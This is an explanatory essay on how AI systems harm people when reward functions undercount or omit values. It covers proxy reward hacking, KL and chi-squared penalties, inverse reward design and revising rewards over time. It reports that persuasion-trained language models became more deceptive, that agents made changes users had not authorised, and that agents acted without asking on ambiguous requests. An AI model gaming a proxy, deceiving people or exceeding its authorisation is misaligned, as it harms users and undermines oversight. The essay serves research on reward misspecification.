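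A statement of values also depends on who writes it. The *Exxon Valdez* interviewers questioned a national sample, whereas a company's staff can write its principles without asking the public. The interviewers also named a tax for protecting the coast, but most principles don't specify a tradeoff. For example, a principle that a chatbot should be kind and honest doesn't determine how much honesty it should give up to spare someone's feelings. Developers could learn more by asking people to compare answers to a bereaved user that give up different amounts of honesty for kindness. This would again rely on comparisons, but the answers would differ in the values the developers wanted to measure.

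## What happens when an AI optimises an undercounted value

Whether developers learn values from comparisons or write them down, some values will probably get too little weight. How much harm this does depends on how hard an AI system pursues its goal, and on whether more of one good can make up for less of another.

### A value counted at a third of its weight

Suppose an AI system spends a budget of 1 on two goods for a person whose utility is log x + log y. A unit of either good costs 1, so the best split is 50–50. The system has inferred only a third of the true weight on y, which is roughly how far house prices seemed to understate the value of clean air in American cities. It maximises

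log x + ⅓ × log y,

and so spends 75 percent on x and 25 percent on y. A smaller budget, B, split correctly, would do the person just as much good if

(B ÷ 2) × (B ÷ 2) = 0.75 × 0.25, so B = 0.866.

The error therefore costs the person about 13 percent of the budget.

Now suppose utility is x + y, and y costs half as much as x. The budget buys one unit of x or two units of y, so the system should buy only y. But it values two units of y at two-thirds of a unit of x, so it buys only x, and the person gets half the possible value. The table shows the loss for other errors in the weight.

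| Weight the system gives y (true weight 1) | Log utility, share spent on y | Log utility, loss as share of budget | Linear utility, loss as share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 40% | 2% | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% | 13% | 50% |
| 1/10 | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

With log utility, an extra unit of a good is worth more when there is less of it, so the system buys some y even if it gives y a low weight. Small errors in the weight do little harm because, near the best split, an extra dollar does about as much good on either item. With linear utility, the system spends everything on whichever good it estimates will give more value per dollar. Underweighting y does no harm until the weight falls below one-half. The system then moves all its spending to the other good, and lowering the weight further does no more harm.

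The order reverses in the last row. Diminishing returns limit the damage when the system undercounts a value, but they make the damage much worse when it leaves a value out completely.

The shape of the system's own reward function matters too. Developers often add up separate rewards, for example for helpfulness and safety. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) points out that several slightly good scores can then hide a disastrous one. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) builds in diminishing returns by replacing each reward r with

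log(1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(r − reference))]),

where the reference is the reward of an acceptable answer. Suppose one answer scores 5 points above the reference for helpfulness and 4 below it for safety, while another exactly matches the reference on both. Simple addition favours the first answer by 1 to 0. After the transformation the totals are about −4.0 and −1.4, so the second wins. This helps only with values that already have a reward.

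### Values left out altogether

People who write contracts, like people who design reward functions, leave out some of what they want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws this parallel with economics, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out how much harm these omissions can do.

In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot's reward function covers only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person but uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a minimum level. The robot keeps raising its reward as far as it can.

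One of their examples is a social media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the feed starts with 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the robot's reward covers only revenue and engagement. At first the robot raises utility, because those two are scarce. If all four attributes reach 5, utility peaks at 20. But the robot keeps going until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, for a total of about 14.1.

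Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could cut it a little more and use the resources this frees to raise its reward.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which the person's losses have no limit:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. More exactly, for any level of utility, the possible states at least that good must form a bounded set.
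- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

For example, suppose the levels of two attributes can sum to at most zero, and each attribute contributes −exp(−s) to utility, where s is its level. With both at zero, utility is −2. If the robot lowers the omitted attribute to −5 to raise the other, utility falls to about −148, and at −10 it is about −22,000. The first condition typically holds when each additional unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less utility than the last.

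If the first condition fails, harm is possible but not certain. Suppose utility is x + y, and the robot can exchange one unit of x for two units of y, in either direction and without limit. A robot that ignores y gives up two units of y for each unit of x, so the person's utility falls by one with each trade. A robot that ignores x makes the opposite trade, and the person gains. If the second condition fails, the losses stop when the omitted attributes reach their lowest levels, as in the feed.

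The theorem describes where optimisation ends, so it doesn't show how soon the losses begin. A weak optimiser might stop while it is still doing good. The model also assumes that every attribute competes for resources, so leaving a value out of the robot's objective might do no harm if satisfying that value takes no resources.

Experiments with language models show a similar pattern after much less optimisation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 percent. In simulated elections, vote share rose by 4.9 percent and disinformation by 22.3 percent. On simulated social media, a 7.5 percent rise in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. Deception increased even though the models were explicitly instructed to be truthful. Simulated audiences may be easier to fool than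 real ones, so the direction of these changes is better evidence than their size.

### Measures that work only under ordinary behaviour

A designer may leave out a value because it usually goes along with something the reward does cover. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes this idea precise by defining a correlated proxy as a reward function whose correlation, r, with the true reward is positive across the situations and actions that occur under some ordinary behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a system trained on the proxy achieves less true reward than the ordinary behaviour did.

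In one traffic simulation, self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the goal is to shorten everyone's journey. The cars were trained to increase average speed, which is a sensible proxy because traffic normally moves faster when journeys take less time. But they learned to block the slip roads, which sped up motorway traffic while the cars behind them stopped completely. Human drivers almost never park on a slip road, so this problem did not show up in ordinary traffic data.

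A reward model that undercounts a value can reward a correlated proxy in the same way. If candid answers are usually also well written, a reward model that measures only writing quality will look accurate until training produces well-written answers that aren't candid.

### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a system can limit the damage by not straying far from ordinary behaviour. If gains are in standard deviations,

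true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)] ÷ r.

Here D is the chi-squared divergence. It measures how much the system's behaviour differs from normal, and it grows quickly when the system often does things that are normally rare. Suppose r is 0.8. If the proxy gain is 1 and D is 1.2, the true gain is at least 0.43. If the system changes its behaviour enough to raise the proxy gain to 3 and D to 100, the true loss could be as large as 3.75.

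RLHF usually uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which penalises rare behaviour less than the chi-squared divergence does. Suppose drivers stop on a slip road in one situation in 1,000, and the system does so in half of them. The KL divergence is 2.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 249. If drivers stop in only one situation in a million, the KL divergence rises to 6.2, while the chi-squared divergence rises to about 250,000.

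The table shows the true reward (higher is better) in four of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns, and the glucose proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Blood glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
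| None (ordinary behaviour) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, with KL penalty on unusual actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, with chi-squared penalty on unusual situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

The glucose results show why keeping each action ordinary isn't enough. A system that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost normal at every step, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. When a chatbot answers a single request, keeping its actions ordinary also keeps the situations it reaches ordinary, but this isn't true for agents that take many steps.

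These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers reported them for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer can't normally observe true reward. The method also needs ordinary behaviour to be good to begin with. If people already neglect a value, a system that stays close to their behaviour will neglect it too.

A KL penalty can also fail if the reward model sometimes makes huge errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls slowly as their size grows, a system can get unlimited reward while being no more useful than the original model. When the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can make the system much more useful. The reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they warned that future models might not.

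In practice the penalty often helps. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that RLHF with a KL penalty raised the win rate of the largest model tested from 26.3 to 52.8 percent. Training with no penalty usually brought only modest gains. Penalising steep gradients mostly did better than the KL penalty.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy can be wrong even about nearly ordinary behaviour. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model learned to avoid committing itself on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, its proxy reward rose while its accuracy fell from 50 to 33 percent, and the recorded KL divergence reached only 0.007. The test had just 84 questions, but accuracy fell on all 16 types of task. The original model presumably gave evasive answers often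 enough that giving more of them barely raised the divergence.

### Staying uncertain about the reward

A system could instead treat its reward function as evidence of what people want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to cross grass and dirt. Her reward function scores dirt above grass and doesn't mention lava, because she never expected any. A robot that takes this function literally may walk into the lava.

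Their method infers which true reward functions would have made Alice's choice a good one in the places she had in mind. None of those places had lava, so a reward function that penalises lava fits her choice as well as one that ignores it. The robot should therefore be uncertain about lava's value. By the same reasoning, an observer who has only seen a driver on roads without playgrounds should be unsure how much she minds driving across a playground.

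Uncertainty alone doesn't change what the robot does. If it gives lava equal odds of being worth 10 points or −10, the average is zero and it walks in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the route with the best worst case. In their simulations, these cautious robots entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. Both kinds did worse when a classifier had already sorted the terrain into grass, dirt or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label some lava as a target, while the cautious robots did worse because the sorting made it harder to work out Alice's possible reward functions and how uncertain to be about them.

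Planning for the worst case protects people from unforeseen harms, but it can make an undercounted benefit harder to get. In the linear example, suppose the system assigns equal probability to a weight on y of one-third and a weight of 1. The average, two-thirds, is enough for it to buy y. If it plans for the worst case, it uses one-third and buys only x. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a cautious robot also avoids an unexpected pot of gold. The result also depends on the starting point. If the system already owned two units of y and evaluated each change by its worst case, it would keep them, because they might be worth twice as much as the x it could get instead.

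The method also requires the true reward to be among the possibilities the robot considers, and it assumes that designers' errors aren't systematic. An economist who wrongly assumes that moving is free will be confident in an estimate that is too low, and a system given the same confidence in that estimate will have no reason to act cautiously.

For language models, developers can estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived a rule for using the result. If the possible rewards follow a bell curve,

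cautious reward = average − variance ÷ (2 × strength of the KL penalty).

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 5 points and two give it 0. The average and the variance are both 4, so with a penalty strength of 1 the cautious reward is 2. A plainer answer that gets 3 points from all ten would score higher. But Hahami and colleagues stress that the rule is only as good as the estimate of uncertainty. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that reward models in such a group often share blind spots. If none of them learned to reward candour, they could all give a dishonest answer the same high score.

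Language models can also ask people what they mean, but they don't do so reliably. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks. In 45 of the tasks the request was ambiguous, such as a request to forward Alice's email when there were two with the same subject. The models had instructions to ask when this happened, but they acted without asking in 38.8 percent of runs on these tasks. On the clear tasks, 4.1 percent of successful runs included a change the user hadn't authorised. For example, a model might reply to a customer as asked and also comment on an internal ticket. The test didn't measure whether these changes did harm.

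Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mainly argue that a system should interpret an instruction in the context it was given for. *The Memory Trap* (2026) shows language models failing to do this. Users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during routine clean-up work, and the agents saved notes for later. In high-stakes tasks, those notes raised the rate of unsafe actions from under 1 percent to between 66 and 81 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to between 35 and 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. When users instead asked for speed on one task, only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that task.

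### Revising the reward over time

People can also correct a reward function once they see its effects. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person can give the robot a new reward at regular intervals or switch it off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone can react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

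They therefore assumed that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for the ones in its reward. The person should then reward the attributes that would currently add the most utility per unit of resources. If the change is small enough, any increase in that reward makes the person better off. In the feed example, the person would reward revenue and engagement at first, then stop the robot when all four attributes reached 5.

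This requires a robot that changes the world slowly and doesn't interfere with the person's attempts to correct it. The person also has to see how every attribute is changing. That is a demanding condition for something like community wellbeing, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as extremely hard to measure.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated revision of the reward model on small language models. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons of the language model's latest answers, retrained the reward model and trained the language model again. The gap between the reward model's scores and the intended reward generally shrank, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds and a small gap remained after the fourth. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best. Starting each round from the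 previous round's model was risky because the model often failed to recover from early mistakes.

In this experiment, a larger reward model replaced human raters. It could score every answer by the intended standard, so the results show how well revision works when raters can recognise what is missing. If human raters can't see a problem, new comparisons may repeat the same omission.

Revising a reward works better when someone can trace the missing cost. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes an agent that learned to restock onions for a simulated business. Its reward for individual decisions rose, but the business's value over 90 days fell. The researchers found that the reward had left out links between decisions, such as suppliers' minimum orders, spoilage over several days and cash that the business needed elsewhere. They fixed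 this by scoring the whole quarter's profit, which they could do because all the missing costs were in money. That isn't true of most of the values that markets and raters miss.

### Reading values from an unbroken vase

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, looked for evidence of people's values in the state of their surroundings. In their example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a door and forgets to tell it not to break a vase on the way. But she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care to avoid it.

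The robot estimates how likely Alice would have been to leave the room as it is under each of many possible reward functions. Suppose that someone who didn't care about the vase would have a 10 percent chance of breaking it on each trip across the room, and a careful person a 0.1 percent chance. After 20 trips, the vase would survive 12 percent of the time with the careless person and 98 percent with the careful one. Finding it intact therefore multiplies the odds that Alice cares about it by about eight. After 40 trips, the factor is about 65.

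This can recover a value that Alice never mentioned and that the robot never saw her act on. It can also show which changes are welcome. In another test, a toy train needed new batteries, and robots that avoided all unnecessary changes let it stop unless their instructions mentioned the train. Shah and colleagues' robot detected that someone had already used a battery to keep the train running, and did the same.

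However, the robot broke a different vase, which stood far from any route Alice would have taken, because the fact that it was intact didn't show that she cared about it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it avoided this vase, because she might have had to walk around it.

The method also requires a model of how the world works and a rough estimate of how long people have been acting in it. A robot that assumes too short a time learns very little, while one that assumes too long a time may infer that someone who has picked only two apples doesn't much want apples. Shah and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds, with a list of relevant features that they wrote themselves. A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), applied the idea to more complex simulated robots by working backwards from what was observed, but concluded that it can't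 fully replace other evidence about the reward.

The method can't detect that people value something if they never had to act to get it. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which people need but did not put in the atmosphere. A remote coastline may be clean only because no tanker has ever passed it, and in that case its condition is no evidence of how much people would mind an oil spill there.
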